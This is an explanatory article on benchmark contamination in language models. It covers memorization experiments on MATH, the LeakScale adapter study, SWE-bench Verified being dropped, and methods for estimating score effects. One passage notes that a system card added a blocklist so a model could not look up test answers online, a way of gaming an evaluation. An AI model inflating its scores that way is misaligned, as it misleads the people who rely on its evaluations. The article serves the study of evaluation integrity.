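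Models forget benchmark questions less completely when copies keep appearing during training. *Train Once, Answer All* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 140 tokens per parameter, with the copies spread over the whole run. Four copies raised the benchmark score by about one point, but 144 copies still raised it by 19. Popular benchmarks on the web are closer to this case, because their questions may appear at any point in training.

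### Copies of a mathematics test

Many newer benchmarks require the model to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination of one such benchmark, MATH, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set.

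With greedy decoding, scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models at up to 10 copies, but jumped almost to the maximum near 100. Bordt and colleagues' model, which was nearly the same size and had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, gained 11 points from only four copies. The likely reason is that a small shift in probability is enough to correct a multiple-choice answer, while a written solution can fail at any token.

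The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so the 100 copies also make up a large share of the training data, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 2% would be 300 billion tokens, which few benchmarks could reach.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the models had learned any mathematics by rewording some problems with the numbers unchanged and changing only the numbers in others. Scores fell to at most 0.04% on both versions, even for models trained on 316 copies, which showed that the models had learned to recite the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

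Loss responded to contamination much earlier than accuracy did. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the test set as training computation C grew:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Without contamination it was 3.59, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 2.7% per token. Almost all the models trained on even one copy had a loss below this limit. The limit is extrapolated from five small models, so it should not be taken literally, but the fall in loss is real. The lower loss had no practical effect on the score. If one copy raises the typical probability of a correct token from 3% to 10%, the loss drops sharply, but the chance of writing a 200-token solution is still practically zero. A likelihood test could therefore detect contamination that had not changed any answers.

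Further training on new web text lowered the test loss of uncontaminated models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, because it diluted the copies of the test. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also helped models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and hurt those that had seen more. On test problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning usually lowered the loss even for contaminated models, so they were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test. A lower benchmark score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less able.

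### Temperature and solution length

Temperature controls how random the output is, from greedy decoding at 0 to ordinary sampling at 1. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on at most 10 copies of the benchmark, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

Raising the sampling temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions because each additional token could depart from the memorized text. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it samples a 100-token solution correctly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% for 400-token solutions.

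Real models usually become more certain of each token as they get further into a memorized solution. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as approximately E + A × t^(−α), with new values of E and α. If E is above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero, the chance falls towards zero more slowly when α is at most 1, and levels off above zero when α is greater than 1, however long the solution is.

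Schaeffer and colleagues overstate the case when they call high temperature a "truth serum" for contamination. Randomness also lowers the scores of models that are really solving the problems, and their uncontaminated models could solve almost nothing, which left little real ability to compare against. A fall in score at high temperature is better evidence of contamination if the same model's score on new problems falls much less.

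### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the score effect in larger models with tasks that models cannot solve by ability alone. (This Singh is not the lead author of the ConTAM study.) Each task is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing, and the model chooses from four candidates. The correct value is the one that an invented private registry assigns to a key in the prompt. The task doesn't reveal that value, so a model that has not seen the registry can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

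Singh created 2,048 such task families, half in each language, and trained two LoRA adapters for each combination of language and base model. One adapter trained on the registry entries for half of the families, and the other trained on the rest. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Both adapters attempted the tasks in every family. The score effect is the accuracy of the adapter that had seen a family's entry minus the accuracy of the one that had not, averaged over families. Because both adapters attempted the same tasks, differences in difficulty cannot explain the result.

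| Model and task | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect on the exact task | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.22 points | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.20 points | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.66 points | 10.31 | 5.60 |
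| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.26 points | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve effects were statistically significant. Their direction is more informative than their size, because Singh ran the adapters at between 28% and 44% of full strength, and other strengths would have produced effects of different sizes. On a real benchmark, a model can also answer some of the leaked questions without prior exposure, so exposure has less room to raise its score. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the reported uncertainty does not include variation between training runs.

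### Why rewording removed the gain in only one experiment

Rewording the problems eliminated the gain for Schaeffer and colleagues but hardly changed it in LeakScale. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| When the model saw the test | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
| Parameters | 34 million to 344 million | 7 billion and 31 billion |
| What it had to recall | A solution of up to about 1,900 tokens | One of four values |
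| What stayed the same after rewording | The numbers and the logic | The key and the four values |

The last two rows probably matter most. In LeakScale, the reworded prompt still contains the unique key, and the model only has to connect that key with a value, so the rest of the wording hardly matters. A reworded MATH problem has no such key, and a small change at the start can prevent the model from recalling the memorized solution. If that happens, the model does not have the mathematical ability to work out the answer instead.

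Model size and the stage of training may also contribute. Larger models are better at recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing, and fine-tuning comes last, so no later training can cause the model to forget. Neither experiment varied these factors separately. Fine-tuning a large model on MATH solutions and then asking for only the final answers to reworded problems would help separate them.

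The version of MATH with changed numbers should be considered separately because the correct answers change too. A model that had memorized only the original answers would fail this version even if it handled new wording well.

Verbatim measures therefore suit some benchmarks much better than others. Schaeffer and colleagues' models gained points by reciting solutions, so a recitation test would have caught the problem. A LeakScale answer is one of four equally likely values, so it contains at most two bits, and a test for 50 matching tokens would never find it. A large fall in score after rewording is good evidence of memorization if uncontaminated models do not show the same fall, but a score that does not fall may still be contaminated.

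### Benchmarks that laboratories no longer trust

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 bugs from public Python projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them, although another model checked the strongest cases for this. Newer models have since replaced all three tested models.

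This is good evidence of presence and recitation, but OpenAI did not publish an effect on scores in points. Its best evidence of such an effect comes from faults in the benchmark. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description does not mention. For a model that has not seen the original fix, such a name is much like an entry in LeakScale's private registry. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled a detail from later release notes. If exposure explained all 31 solutions, they would account for 6.2 points of its score.

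OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its tasks in training instead of ability. This is plausible for the last few points, because many of the tasks left to solve are faulty, but the evidence does not show it for the whole score. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

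Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, still reported results for SWE-bench Verified but had a separate section on contamination, covering SWE-bench and two benchmarks that use images. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of that document, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each generated fix with the original and estimate the probability that it was memorized. The difficulty is that two programmers may write the same short fix independently. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed results for three other versions of SWE-bench but not for Verified. It also included a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, presumably to stop the model from finding answers online during the test, which would inflate its score without any memorization.

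### The score effect as a counterfactual

What a reader of a benchmark score wants to know is how the same model would have done without the exposure:

score effect = score of the model as trained − score if trained without the test material

The effect of contamination can be measured in the same way as counterfactual memorization, by comparing models trained with and without certain data, but using the share of correct answers instead of how well the model predicts a text. The second model is trained without anything that reveals the test, including forum posts and translations.

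Developers can avoid retraining a frontier model to correct a benchmark score by randomizing its exposure to the benchmark before training, as Bordt and colleagues did, and Wei and colleagues did with the Hubble models. Several experiments can also share one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* describes ten experiments in a single run, which together changed only 1.8% of the training data and had little effect on the model's overall performance. A developer could also remove a random half of a public benchmark from the training data and compare the model's scores on the two halves. For SWE-bench Verified, each half would have 250 tasks. At a score of about 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points either way, so only a large effect would be detectable.

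Outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot say what to remove, but they can write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. Suppose a model scores 78% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while models known not to have seen either set score 75% and 71%. The new questions are about 4 points harder, so contamination accounts for the other 4 points or so of the first model's drop. This estimate depends on the assumption that the new questions are harder by the same amount for every model.

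Contamination is harder to deal with when it comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Developers train models on many tasks and reward successful answers. If some tasks come from a benchmark, the model can learn which answers succeed without ever seeing a reference solution, so a search for leaked solutions would find nothing. Tan and colleagues' models learned no planted secrets this way because they almost never guessed one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, though, a model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, and the reward can then reinforce the correct answer. Singh cites research suggesting that training after pretraining can make contamination harder to detect.

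The counterfactual is still well defined in this case, because the developer could have left those tasks out. But if the developer replaced them with thousands of close imitations, the score might hardly change, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the model had learned a skill or prepared for one test. Factual questions raise the same problem, as ConTAM's developers point out, because a model can know a fact only if its training data contained it in some form. The score effect therefore has a definite value only after the researcher has stated what counts as test material.

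### The four tests applied to contamination

| Measure | Rises with the harm? | Low when there is no harm? | Can anyone compute it on real models? | Keeps its meaning with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap count | Loosely, and not for paraphrases | No, half a benchmark can match without any gain | Only with the training data | Poorly, because the effect of a copy depends on model and dataset size |
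| Recitation probe | Yes for long solutions, no for short answers | No, a model may recite what it could have solved | Yes, even on commercial chatbots | Only with new questions for comparison, since better models guess better |
| Likelihood tests | Loosely, since loss can fall long before answers change | No, for the same reason | Yes, with token probabilities | Poorly, since larger training sets can weaken the signal |
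| ConTAM's estimated gain | Yes, if flagged and clean questions are equally hard | Not always, since flagged questions may be easier | Only with the training data | Yes, if the threshold is chosen again for each model |
| Fall in score after rewording | Only for gains that depend on the wording | Yes, if the new wording is no harder | Yes | Yes, with unexposed models for comparison |
| Fall in score on new questions | Yes | Yes, after correcting for difficulty | Yes, but someone has to write them | Yes, until the new questions leak |
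| Random exposure | Yes | Yes | Only the developer can | Yes, but each result applies to one model and number of copies |

Random exposure gives the most trustworthy estimate. For people outside the company, new questions are the best substitute. Both methods are less precise on smaller benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. An error that large could easily hide an effect of a few points on scores.
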